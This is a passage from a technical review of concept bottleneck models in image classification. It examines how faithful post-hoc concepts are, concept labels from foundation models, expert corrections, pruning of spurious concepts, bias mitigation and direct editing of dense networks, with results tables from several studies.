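Editing a "stripes" score is useful only if the score tracks stripes. Before post-hoc bottlenecks existed, Koh and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the concepts from dense networks that had learned only the task. These probes are linear classifiers on a network's internal values. On the birds, they got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for concept bottleneck models. On the knees, their error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models, in units of each concept's standard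 deviation. A concept vector from an SVM is the same kind of probe, so a network that never had to represent a concept may not have a good direction for it. The comparison covers two tasks and networks from 2020, and a network trained on more varied data, such as CLIP, may represent more concepts.

High task accuracy does not show that a bottleneck's vectors represent the concepts they are named for. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept vectors with random ones. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors and approached that of the original classifier. Bottlenecks with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than random ones of the same size.

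Their explanation extends the linear argument above. Representations often vary along far fewer directions than they have dimensions. If a representation varies along only three directions, three random scores give three equations with three unknowns, so a label predictor can recover the representation exactly. The random scores then work as well as the original network, even though they are meaningless.

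Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the concepts themselves on Elements, a set of synthetic images in 36 classes, where each object has a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. They trained the concept layer on several sources of concept labels and then tried two label predictors on the same concept scores. One learned its weights from those scores. The other applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes, so it could be accurate only if each score measured the concept it was named for.

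| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task images | Answers, learned predictor | Answers, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, images of a very different kind | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
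| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

None of the failures were visible with the learned predictor. In the second row, the researchers learned the concepts from images such as abstract patterns, which share a concept like "striped" with the task's images but look quite different. The concept layer was 98% accurate on those images, so checking it on its own examples would not have revealed the problem either. This matters because researchers usually borrow example images from another dataset.

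Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no concept labels for the task. The more easily a simple classifier can tell the borrowed images from the task images by their representations, the worse the concept vectors are likely to transfer. Across pairs of their four image sets, this measure had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the actual error, though all four sets were synthetic.

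The rows with labels from other models fail for another reason. Grounding DINO is an object detector that accepts text descriptions, and it often failed to find the concepts in these simple drawings. Its concept accuracy was still 85%, probably because most concepts are absent from any one image, so "absent" is usually the right answer. Under the correct rule, the model trained on its labels did barely better than guessing, which would give 2.8%.

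Random label errors do much less harm because they tend to cancel during training. In a linear concept layer, wrong labels leave the best solution unchanged if the average of (c̃ − c) × h(x) is zero, where c̃ is the supplied label and c the true one. That is, the errors must not depend on anything in the representation. A labeler that reports "boat" whenever it detects water violates this condition, and the concept layer learns to detect water. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labelers by the correlation between their label errors and the representations, but the size of the errors matters too. This correlation ranked Grounding DINO best (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), although the model trained on its labels did worst in the table.

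### Concepts labelled by foundation models

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, ran a broader test on datasets with human concept labels. They used foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks, to supply concept labels. These models were CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA, which answers questions about images. Every method used the same concept list as the human annotators.

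Label quality varied greatly between datasets. On the birds, 97% of Grounding DINO's positive labels were right (its precision), and it found 90% of the concepts that were present (its recall). On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, precision was 56% and recall was 54%. On Shapes3D, the computer-generated scenes of simple objects, CLIP's precision was only 32% and its recall 30%, although the concepts were plain colours and shapes.

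Debole and colleagues then trained bottleneck models with these labels. They did not test Yuksekgonul and colleagues' own model, but they treat its CLIP version as equivalent to LaBo, which feeds CLIP's similarity scores directly to the label predictor. The table gives answer quality (F1, which combines precision and recall) and then concept quality (AUC).

| Source of concepts | Shapes3D | Faces | Birds |
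|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, ordinary bottleneck | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| CLIP scores used directly (LaBo) | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| CLIP scores used as training targets | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO labels | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

Oddly, so many models have a concept AUC below 0.5, which is worse than chance, that the concept figures are safer as a rough ordering than as exact values. The ordering is clear enough. On the birds, the model trained on CLIP scores named species about as well as the one trained on human labels, but its concept predictions were far worse. On the faces, the three models in the table that relied on CLIP or Grounding DINO were slightly better than the ordinary bottleneck at predicting gender from 39 other concepts, but much worse at predicting the concepts themselves.

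Debole and colleagues expect larger models to label concepts better, though at a higher cost. Starting from the network's own features instead of a fixed list of words does not guarantee good names either. Byrman et al. (2025), in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated tests of a method that finds internal features and then names them. Many of the active features did not match their names.

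### Why a correction is harder to define

In an ordinary bottleneck, an expert can enter 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent", at least when the label predictor takes probabilities. Projection scores have no such standard values. The SVM classifies a concept as present when ⟨h, v⟩ + b > 0, where b is a learned constant. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' score s leaves out b, so the boundary between absent and present lies at s = −b/‖v‖², a different number for each concept. A score of 0 could mean "clearly absent" for stripes and "present" for grass. Leaving out b does not affect predictions, because the label predictor has its own constant, but it leaves the expert without an obvious number to enter. Concept vectors taken from text have no such boundary.

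An experimenter could follow Koh and colleagues and substitute the 5th and 95th percentiles of each score, but the choice would be just as arbitrary and would cause the same trouble with rare concepts. Shi and colleagues, whose bottleneck also sits on a fixed CLIP network, used a fixed increase for each present concept and had to try several sizes. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) swaps the logits of a concept's possible values in image generators. This keeps the corrected values within the usual range without estimating how far to move them, but it requires a separate logit for each value.

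The vectors also overlap. In the earlier example, the image had a stripes score of 2 and a grass score of 1.6. Suppose the expert decides that there are no stripes, and assume for simplicity that a score of 0 means "absent". There are two ways to make this correction.

| Correction | Stripes score | Grass score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.6 |
| Overwrite the stripes score only | 0 | 1.6 |
| Subtract the stripes vector from the representation until its score is 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

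The second method lowers the grass score because the two vectors point partly in the same direction. Either result can be wrong. If the image shows grass, the second method makes an accurate score less accurate. If the grass score was high only because of the supposed stripes, the first method leaves the error uncorrected. Overwriting one score can also create a combination of scores that no image could produce when there are more concepts than independent directions in the representation.

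*Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a newer design that expresses each representation as a sum of a few concept vectors and trains the label predictor on the rebuilt representation. With this design, a component shared by two concepts need not count in full for both, and a user could change one coefficient and rebuild the representation. How the shared component is divided between the concepts still depends on the decomposition.

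Corrections can work in bottlenecks derived from a trained network when the concepts have true yes-or-no values. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (2023) extracts several interpretable models from one network, each covering part of the data. On the bird images, entering the true values of 20 concepts for the harder images raised accuracy from 91% to 96%. An oracle supplied the values, so this result is optimistic, like those of the other bird experiments.

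In the hybrid version, overwriting the stripes score changes f(s(x)) but leaves r(h(x)) unchanged, so the residual can counteract a correction, as it can in the other models with a side channel.

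## Pruning a spurious concept

Pruning deletes a faulty weight, such as one that makes "dog" count as evidence for "table", so that it no longer affects predictions for any image. Correcting a concept score on one photograph leaves the weight unchanged.

### Setting a weight to zero and rescaling the rest

Suppose three concepts count towards "table": dog with a weight of 3, legs with 2 and wood with 1. Pruning sets the first weight to 0. The weights for "table" then add up to 3 instead of 6, while the other classes keep theirs, so "table" is at a disadvantage in every comparison. To make up for this, Yuksekgonul and colleagues rescale the weights that remain for that class:

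w̃ᵢ = wᵢ (1 + ‖w_P‖₁ / ‖w_R‖₁).

Here w_P is the pruned weights, w_R is the remaining weights, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. In the example, the factor is 1 + 3/3 = 2, so the weight on legs becomes 4, the weight on wood becomes 2, and the sum is 6 again.

The next table shows both steps applied to four invented photographs, with concept scores between 0 and 1. The model answers "table" if that class scores higher than every other class. The photograph of the dog on the beach scores 1 for legs because the dog has legs. The photograph of the stove scores 1 for wood and 0.5 for legs because the stove stands next to a wooden cabinet with short legs.

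| Photograph | Best other class | "Table", unedited | "Table", pruned | "Table", pruned and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table with a dog | 4 | 6 (right) | 3 (wrong) | 6 (right) |
| Table with a cat | 4 | 3 (wrong) | 3 (wrong) | 6 (right) |
| Dog on a beach | 3 | 5 (wrong) | 2 (right) | 4 (wrong) |
| Stove by a cabinet | 3.5 | 2 (right) | 2 (right) | 4 (wrong) |

Pruning alone cannot correct the prediction for the table with the cat, because the dog score there is already 0 and the deleted weight contributed nothing. Rescaling corrects it by doubling the weights on legs and wood, but this also raises the "table" score of the stove and of the dog on the beach. All three versions of the model get two photographs right, but someone who tested only on tables without dogs would see accuracy rise from 0% to 100%.

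Real concept scores are rarely exactly 0 when a concept is absent, and the projection scores of a post-hoc bottleneck can be negative. A dog score of −0.5 would lower the "table" score of a photograph without a dog by 1.5, and pruning would remove that reduction. So pruning alone can help a little on real images.

### Ten shifts in MetaShift

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on MetaShift in ten scenarios, each with five classes, such as beach, computer, motorcycle, stove and table. In each scenario, one class appeared with one concept in training and a different one in the test. For example, every table was photographed with a dog in training and with a cat in the test. The researchers had created the spurious link, so they knew which concept to prune. They set its weight to zero for the affected class only.

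The reference is the same model fine-tuned on photographs from the test conditions and evaluated on held-out ones. The table shows average accuracy over the ten scenarios.

| Model | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled | Fine-tuned on target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.750 | 0.859 |
| Bottleneck with residual | 0.657 | 0.672 | 0.713 | 0.861 |

Editing the plain bottleneck raised accuracy by 0.093, almost half of the 0.202 gain from fine-tuning, and needed no images from the new conditions. About two thirds of the edit's gain came from rescaling. Pruning alone raised accuracy in five of the ten scenarios, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in three. After rescaling, accuracy was higher than before the edit in eight scenarios and unchanged in two.

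Results varied widely between scenarios. For cars that had appeared with cats in training, accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.84, which matched fine-tuning. For beds that had appeared with dogs, it stayed at 0.76, while fine-tuning reached 0.92. Each class had at most 50 test photographs, so one image changes a scenario's result by at least two percentage points.

These figures seem to cover only the class whose accompanying concept changed. Nearly all the accuracies that Yuksekgonul and colleagues list for single scenarios are multiples of 0.02, as 50 photographs would give, whereas five classes together would give multiples of 0.004. If the figures do cover only that class, the experiment cannot show whether a model recognises tables better or just answers "table" more often, and rescaling pushes the model towards answering "table" more often.

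Adding a residual reduced the gain from pruning and rescaling from 0.093 to 0.058. The residual still has access to the network's information about dogs. If it adds 2 to the "table" score whenever there is a dog, deleting the weight on the named concept and rescaling does not change that 2. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also attribute the smaller gain to information about the spurious concept that remains in the residual. For keyboards photographed with dogs, the edit raised the hybrid model's accuracy from 0.40 to 0.56, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.94.

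### Letting people choose what to prune

In practice, nobody tells the developer which concept is spurious, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked 30 volunteers, all machine-learning practitioners or researchers, to find it. They built nine new scenarios, such as keyboards with cats, cars in snow and televisions beside fireplaces. This time the concepts were everyday words with vectors from CLIP.

For each scenario, a volunteer saw the five classes, the class of interest and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for it. The task was to make edits that would help the model recognise this class in the real world, and the instructions suggested removing concepts that seemed unrelated to it. Volunteers saw no accuracy figures until the end. On average, they removed 3.65 of the ten concepts and took 34 seconds per scenario.

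The researchers compared these choices with random and greedy pruning of the same number of concepts from the same ten. Greedy pruning used the test data to repeatedly remove the concept whose removal raised test accuracy most. The table gives accuracy on the class of interest.

| Model | Unedited | Random pruning | Users' pruning | Greedy pruning | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 0.620 | 0.604 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.824 |
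| Bottleneck with residual | 0.642 | 0.622 | 0.736 | 0.766 | 0.856 |

Users gained 0.099 on the plain bottleneck, while random pruning lost 0.016 and fine-tuning gained 0.204. All 30 users improved the model on average over the scenarios, and eight improved it in every one. Removing concepts at random did not help, so the users' gain depended on which concepts they removed.

The gains again varied widely around the average. Keyboards with cats rose from 0.52 to 0.79 and account for about 30% of the total gain. Paintings with lamps gained less than 3 points, and televisions with fireplaces gained about 4.

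Yuksekgonul and colleagues mention only pruning in their description of the study, but they probably rescaled as well. CLIP's similarity between an image and a phrase is nearly always positive, so deleting positive weights without rescaling would lower the score of the class of interest on almost every image, and its accuracy could hardly rise.

#### What happened to the other classes

The accuracies in the table cover only the class of interest, as they seem to in the first experiment. For the user study, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also list accuracy over all five classes. For the plain bottleneck, it averaged 80.3% before editing and 82.2% after users' pruning, a gain of 1.9 points. A gain of 9.9 points in one of five equally large classes should add 2.0 points overall if nothing else changes. The other four classes therefore lost almost no accuracy, so the edit did well on locality.

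Fine-tuning added 20.4 points on the class of interest, but overall accuracy ended at 79.9%, slightly below the unedited model's. The other classes must therefore have lost between five and six points each on average. A developer who cared about all five classes would have preferred the users' edits, at least on these small datasets. This result supports pruning better than the comparison that Yuksekgonul and colleagues put first, in which pruning recovers about half of fine-tuning's gain.

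#### Why the residual mattered less

With a residual, users gained 0.094, almost as much as without one, whereas in the first experiment the residual cut the gain by more than a third. Nobody measured how much each residual contributed to the answers, so any explanation of this difference is a guess.

The concept list probably matters most. The first experiment used the 170 general concepts, and the second used the CLIP words, which had brought the plain bottleneck closer to the original network on other datasets. The better the concepts fit the training photographs, the less the residual has to learn, including about cats and dogs.

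The number of deleted concepts may also matter. Users removed three or four per scenario, while the researchers removed one. If "cat", "pet" and "fur" all count towards "keyboard", deleting all three removes more of the cue than deleting one. The two experiments also used different networks and scenarios, and the gap of 0.035 in the first comes from only ten small tests.

#### What the users knew

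The volunteers had more help than a developer would have. They knew which class was affected, and the misleading cue was usually an object that obviously didn't belong, such as a cat in the list for "keyboard". But a misleading cue in skin-lesion images might look reasonable in a list of concepts.

They also saw only ten weights per class. Midavaine and colleagues found about 500 non-zero weights in a post-hoc bottleneck for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, as cited in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026). That averages about 50 per class, so a list of ten would leave out about four fifths of them.

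Finally, the study did not try editing a dense network with the same information. The bottleneck's concept vectors are in the original network's representation space, so a developer who knows that cats are irrelevant to identifying keyboards could try to remove the cat direction from the network's final layer. Without that comparison, the study shows that concept knowledge is useful, but not that the bottleneck makes it useful.

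### Attempts to repeat the result

Midavaine and colleagues could not reproduce the editing result. In 2026, Bénard and colleagues repeated part of the MetaShift experiment with six shifts and about ten concepts per class, pruning without rescaling. The table gives accuracy over all five classes. The second model replaces the linear label predictor with a sum of curves, one for each concept, derived from decision trees.

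| Label predictor | Unedited | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.850 | 0.781 |
| One curve per concept | 0.848 | 0.831 |

Pruning harmed the linear model in five of the six shifts and changed nothing in the sixth. The worst case was a model that had learned to recognise beds from photographs with cats. It recognised 78% of the beds in photographs with dogs before the researchers deleted the weight on "cat", and none of them afterwards. Accuracy on the other four classes stayed the same or improved.

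The linear model cannot have relied entirely on the shortcut, as Bénard and colleagues conclude it did, because before pruning it still found most of the beds in test photographs that showed dogs instead of cats. Their concept scores are CLIP similarities stretched to run from 0 to 1, so a photograph without a cat still gets a "cat" score above zero. The large weight on "cat" therefore probably acted partly as a constant added to the "bed" score, which pruning removed. Rescaling is meant to correct this kind of imbalance, but the experiment did not include it.

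The same researchers tried a different edit on CIFAR-10, deleting clearly irrelevant concepts that counted in favour of a class, such as "the wing" for "car" or "radiator" for "cat". Deleting 13 concepts from the linear model lowered its accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%, while deleting five from the curve-based model lowered its accuracy from 96.2% to 95.1%. Part of the difference comes from the number of deletions. Still, the linear model's 11-point drop shows that it was using the nonsensical concepts, and we can't tell from their names what they contributed.

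### What the remaining concepts still carry

Because of leakage, deleting "dog" does not delete everything the model has recorded about dogs. In the toy model, the dog's own legs raise the score for "legs", and rescaling doubles the effect. Schmalwasser and colleagues showed that even random scores can rebuild a representation, so the concepts that remain from a long list may replace the deleted one almost completely.

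Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) tested pruning on gender bias in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*. They trained models to name the activity in a photograph, choosing from 200 verbs. The proportion of men and women in their 20,792 images varies by activity. A language model wrote the list of concepts, and CLIP scored each image on them.

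Bias amplification compares how well a person's gender can be guessed from the model's answers with how well it can be guessed from the true labels, after random changes have made those labels as inaccurate as the model. If the model's answers give the better guess, its mistakes correlate with gender more than chance would explain. The bottleneck amplified bias by 8.19%, and a dense classifier on the same CLIP representation by 8.68%. So the concept layer removed very little of the bias, although most of its concepts have nothing to do with gender.

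Tong and colleagues then asked a language model to rate the concepts, removed the 46 most gendered ones and retrained the label predictor. Fairness did not improve. They suspect that the retrained predictor used other concepts that carried the same information. Keeping the old weights and setting the concepts to zero only at test time reduced bias amplification by 0.3 points. Removing the 50 concepts that best predicted gender lowered it by 0.5 points. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 points with each edit.

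Pruning is difficult partly because the information is spread over many small contributions. For one photograph of someone frying food, 332 concepts contributed to the model's correct answer, and the 307 weakest added up to about as much as the eight strongest. When the model used only the top 25, which included "a stove" and "a kitchen", it answered "cooking" instead. Someone who prunes from a list of the ten largest weights will therefore miss most of the concepts that contribute to such an answer.

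Choosing which concepts to remove was also hard. The concepts that best predicted gender included "a necktie" and "a blouse", but also "clay", "a mat" and "a goal". Some, such as "a nurse" and "a football", are useful for recognising activities, so removing them could make the model fairer but less accurate.

Adversarial training worked better. Tong and colleagues trained the label predictor against a second network that predicts the person's gender from the model's output, so that the predictor learns to make that prediction as hard as possible. The method needs gender labels but no concepts, so they could also apply it to the dense classifier.

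| Model | Bias amplification before | After adversarial training | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense classifier | 8.68% | 7.21% | 44.10% | 42.83% |
| Sparse bottleneck | 8.19% | 6.87% | 41.51% | 40.06% |
| Bottleneck that keeps only the strongest concept scores | 7.84% | 6.29% | 43.35% | 42.69% |

This is one of the few comparisons in which a bottleneck and a dense model received the same information, and the two gained about equally. The third model ended with the lowest bias, mainly because it started lower. For text classifiers, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a small bottleneck built from 20 hand-chosen keywords did better than editing the internal features of one language model, but worse than editing those of another.

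### Removal followed by retraining

Enouen and Galhotra accept that the remaining concepts can replace a deleted one, and try to change the training data so that the replacement no longer helps the model. In their method, CBDebug, a person marks the unwanted concepts, and three steps follow before retraining.

The model first scores every training image on the marked concepts, which tells the method how strongly, say, "beach" or "forest" appears in each picture. Nobody has to label the images by hand. Next, the method gives each image a weight. It trains a small classifier to tell the real pairs of concept scores and class labels from pairs in which someone has shuffled the labels. If η is the estimated probability that a pair is a shuffled one, the image's weight is

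u = η / (1 − η).

Suppose there are 50 waterbirds, 45 of them on water, and 50 landbirds, 45 of them on land. Waterbirds on water make up 45% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so each gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.56. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so each gets a weight of 5. After weighting, the 45 common images of each bird type count as much as 25, and so do the five rare ones, so the background no longer predicts the bird.

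The last step alters some of the images with low weights. For a bottleneck with text concepts, it blends the photograph (75%) with a picture of one of the marked concepts (25%) and keeps the label. For example, it may blend a photograph of a waterbird on water with a picture of bamboo.

Enouen and Galhotra tested this with six computer science students, who marked concepts in two tasks. The first uses Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, where the training images mostly show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The second is to tell cats from dogs in a version of MetaShift where the animal correlates with whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. The table shows accuracy in percent for post-hoc bottlenecks. The "worst group" is the combination of class and background on which the model does worst.

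| Model | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Cats and dogs, average | Cats and dogs, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.5 | 25.8 | 92.9 | 84.5 |
| Concepts removed | 61.2 | 13.9 | 89.0 | 73.9 |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 66.9 | 33.2 | 93.1 | 84.4 |
| Removed, then retraining with weights only | 80.0 | 55.6 | 93.1 | 87.3 |
| CBDebug | 73.6 | 51.9 | 93.4 | 89.3 |

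Removal alone nearly halved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. These bottlenecks used only about 10 to 30 concepts, and Enouen and Galhotra think the dominant shortcut had kept the models from learning others. They set the removed concepts' weights to zero without rescaling, so some of the drop in accuracy may again come from imbalance between the classes.

Ordinary retraining helped a little on the birds and not at all on the cats and dogs. The lists of top concepts suggest that the model switched to other background concepts. The original model had relied on "beach", "sea", "harbor" and "forest". After removal and retraining, "water" and "bamboo" were among its strongest concepts. After CBDebug, the top concepts all described birds, for example "duck-like body" and "orange wings".

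CBDebug roughly doubled worst-group accuracy on the birds, but only to 51.9%, which is about chance level for two classes. The result also had a standard deviation of 16 points between sessions. Retraining with the weights alone did better on this dataset, so the blended images don't help everywhere. CBDebug was also the best method, by a smaller margin, for PIP-Net, a different kind of model that finds its own concepts in the form of image patches. It raised PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy on the birds from 71.9% to 79.4%, compared with 74.4% for removal alone. PIP-Net had 100 to 200 concepts, so it had more concepts left to use after removal.

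People disagreed about which text concepts were spurious. Two students who judged the same post-hoc model agreed on average 51% of the time for the birds and 45% for the cats and dogs, compared with 98% and 82% for the image patches. When a language model replaced the students, it removed more concepts. On the birds, CBDebug with the language model's feedback reached 58.3% worst-group accuracy, while removal alone fell to 2.5%. On a set of celebrity faces, where the task was to predict hair colour and the shortcut was gender, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

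Bénard and colleagues saw the same pattern on Waterbirds with their curve-based model. When they removed the background concepts without retraining, the model classified most birds as landbirds. It correctly classified 97.7% of landbirds on water but only 36.1% of waterbirds on water, down from 89.3%. When they retrained it on the bird concepts alone, overall accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.7%, and accuracy improved for both landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Ordinary retraining was enough here, probably because they limited the model to concepts that describe the bird, so it could not use other background concepts instead.

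### Estimating the retrained model

Retraining both halves of a large model for every edit takes a lot of compute. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu et al., 2024) and *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describe similar methods that avoid retraining by using influence functions, which estimate how a trained model's parameters would change if the training data changed.

Removing a concept leaves the encoder with one fewer output, so its old and new parameters no longer line up. The 2026 method handles this by keeping the deleted concept's row of parameters but fixing it at zero. It estimates how all the other parameters would shift under that restriction, then drops the row. For the label predictor, it likewise treats the concept as an input that is always zero.

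This saves computation, but it still approximates the model that ordinary retraining without the concept would give. In Enouen and Galhotra's tests, that model raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 25.8% to 33.2% and did not improve it on the cats and dogs. Even a perfect estimate would therefore leave most of the shortcut in place whenever other concepts can carry it.

### A bottleneck that needed no edit

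Koh and colleagues had already tested concept bottleneck models on a spurious cue in 2020, without editing the models. They used TravelingBirds, a dataset in which each species' background changes between training and test. Standard networks misidentified the species in 63% of test images, compared with 48% for concept bottleneck models.

The concept list for the birds includes wing colours and beak shapes but no backgrounds, such as forests or beaches. Pruning could not have helped here because there was no background concept to remove, and the background could affect the answer only by distorting the bird concepts. The concept bottleneck model's advantage probably arises because many species share an attribute. Black wings appear on dozens of species and so on many backgrounds, which means the background predicts wing colour poorly even when it predicts the species perfectly.

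This protection came from labels for 112 attributes on the training images, which is far more information than a user gives by crossing out "dog". Even with those labels, the bottlenecks made about twice as many errors as they did on the ordinary bird photographs. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the bottleneck from the effect of the extra labels.

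## Editing the dense network directly

A post-hoc bottleneck replaces the final layer of a trained network with concept scores and a new label predictor. A developer who has found concept directions in the network's representation could instead keep the whole network and edit the representation. If this works as well as intervening on a bottleneck, experts can correct a dense network without one.

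### Moving the representation until a probe agrees

In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) developed a way to edit a dense network directly. They split a trained network in two at a middle layer. The first part, h, turns the image x into a representation z = h(x), and the second part, m, turns z into the answer.

They first train a probe q, a small classifier that predicts the concepts from z. This takes a modest set of images with concept labels, while the much larger training set needs none. When an expert supplies concept values c′, they look for a new representation z′ that is as close as possible to z but from which the probe predicts c′:

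minimise d(z, z′) subject to q(z′) = c′.

Here d is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance. In practice they solve an easier version by gradient descent, starting from z:

minimise λ K(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′).

K is the concept loss, and λ weights agreement with the expert relative to staying close to z. For concepts the expert does not intervene on, c′ keeps the probe's prediction. Then m computes the new answer from z′.

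In the earlier example of stripes and grass, the image had the representation (2, 0.5), with a stripes score of 2 and a grass score of 1.6. Overwriting the stripes score with 0 left the representation unchanged, and subtracting the stripes vector also lowered the grass score to 0.4. Under Laguna and colleagues' first formula, the edited representation is the nearest one with a stripes score of 0 and a grass score of 1.6. This is (0, 2), because 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The rest of the network then receives a representation that matches the expert's value for stripes and keeps the probe's original score for grass.

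The choice of the weight λ is still arbitrary. The probe gives a probability and the expert enters 0 or 1, so the concept loss keeps falling as the probability approaches her value, and only the distance term limits how far the representation moves. The weight therefore controls the size of the edit, as the 5th and 95th percentiles did for Koh and colleagues. Laguna and colleagues used 0.8 without tuning it, and larger values made corrections more effective. But on synthetic data, a value of 0.4 already pushed many edited representations outside the region that unedited ones occupy, at least along the two main directions of variation. The second half of the network was not trained on such inputs.

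The effect of corrections also depends on the distance measure. On the animal photographs, corrections improved an untouched network's score with Euclidean distance but slightly lowered it with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors.

### Measuring intervenability and training for it

Laguna and colleagues also gave a formal definition of how much a model gains from corrections, which they call intervenability. For a dense network it is

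average of [T(m(z), y) − T(m(z′), y)],

where T is the task loss. The average runs over images and over the corrections that a chosen policy would make, for example a random half of the concepts. For a bottleneck, f(ĉ) and f(c′) take the places of m(z) and m(z′). If a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% before a correction and 80% after it, its log loss falls from 0.51 to 0.22, so this image contributes 0.29. The harm that Verghese and colleagues measured is the same difference with the sign reversed, for one fixed set of concepts.

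A high value doesn't always mean a better model, because the measure depends on the model's predictions before correction. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 95% can gain at most 0.05, whereas one at 50% can gain up to 0.69. Laguna and colleagues add that if the listed concepts don't predict the answer, a good network shouldn't rely on them, and so shouldn't respond when they are corrected.

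The measure is differentiable, so they also used it for training. Fine-tuning minimises a mixture of two losses,

(1 − β) T(m(h(x)), y) + β T(m(z′), y),

with z′ computed as above. They set β to 1, which drops the loss on unedited representations. In this setting only m changes, while h and the probe stay fixed. In each step, an oracle enters the true values of a random half of the concepts, and m learns to give the right answer from the edited representation.

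This is close to the loss L_int that Espinosa Zarlenga later added to bottlenecks with residuals, except that L_int has the oracle correct every concept. Fine-tuning should help because an untouched m need not respond when z moves along a probe's direction. Fine-tuning teaches m that movement in those directions is reliable evidence about the answer.

### Results by dataset

Laguna and colleagues compared the untouched network and its fine-tuned version with a jointly trained concept bottleneck model (CBM) and a post-hoc bottleneck. The CBM needed concept labels for the whole training set, while the others used them only for the smaller validation set.

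The synthetic data had 50,000 examples and 30 concepts. In one version the concepts determined the answer, and in the other the answer also depended on 90 unlisted factors. The real images were animals, birds, the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10 with concept labels from CLIP, and chest X-rays. An oracle supplied all the corrections. The table gives the AUROC (called AUC in earlier sections) before any correction, where Laguna and colleagues list it, and then the effect of correcting concepts.

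| Data | Untouched dense network | Fine-tuned dense network | Joint CBM | Post-hoc bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, complete concepts | 0.686, gains | 0.695, gains about as much as the CBM | 0.713, gains strongly | 0.707, gains slightly less than the fine-tuned network |
| Synthetic, incomplete concepts | gains, stays ahead of the CBM | gains more | behind the dense networks | gets worse |
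| Animals | 0.996, gains | 0.996, ends ahead of the CBM | 0.988, gains strongly | 0.996, gains strongly |
| Birds | gains | lower start, gains much more | performs very well | lower start, does worse than the fine-tuned network |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.879, gains | 0.873, best after correction | not trained | 0.888, behind the fine-tuned network |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.789, no gain | 0.808, ends ahead of the CBM | 0.765, gains less | 0.801, little gain or a loss |

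The results for the untouched networks are the best evidence on whether a bottleneck is necessary. These networks gained from corrections on every dataset except the X-rays, despite having no concept training. On the synthetic data with complete concepts, they gained much less than the CBM, whose structure matched the process that generated the data. With incomplete concepts, the dense networks did better than the CBM because they could still use the factors missing from the concept set.

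Before any concepts were corrected, the fine-tuned network was rarely much less accurate than the original, although the fine-tuning loss ignored unedited inputs. The exception was the bird data, where both the fine-tuned network and the post-hoc bottleneck were visibly less accurate than the original. Laguna and colleagues attribute this to a weak link between the concepts and what the network had learned. This fits Koh and colleagues' finding that probes on a dense network predicted bird attributes much less accurately than a CBM did.

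Fine-tuning also needed few concept labels. On the synthetic data, corrections still had a clear effect when the labelled set shrank to 0.5% of its original size, about 50 examples. As the set shrank, corrections became sharply less effective for both the post-hoc bottleneck and a CBM trained on the same examples.

Two simpler ways of adding concept knowledge did worse. One continued training the whole network with concept prediction as a side task. The other fed the concepts into m as extra inputs, set to 0.5 when unknown. On the synthetic data with incomplete concepts, both resulting networks improved less from corrections than the untuned network did. So training with concept labels does not by itself make a network easier to correct.

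The usual caveat applies to the animal and bird results, because all members of a species share the same labels. During fine-tuning, half of an animal's 85 true attributes may be enough to identify its species, and m can learn to predict the species from the edited representation. The synthetic data and the X-rays do not have this problem.

### What the X-ray result can support

Laguna and colleagues state in their summary that fine-tuned dense networks are more intervenable than CBMs on chest X-rays. They used 54,276 images from a Boston hospital, with 14 yes-or-no labels that a program had extracted from the radiologists' reports. The models had to predict one label, whether the X-ray shows any finding. The other 13, including pneumonia, fracture and support devices, served as concepts.

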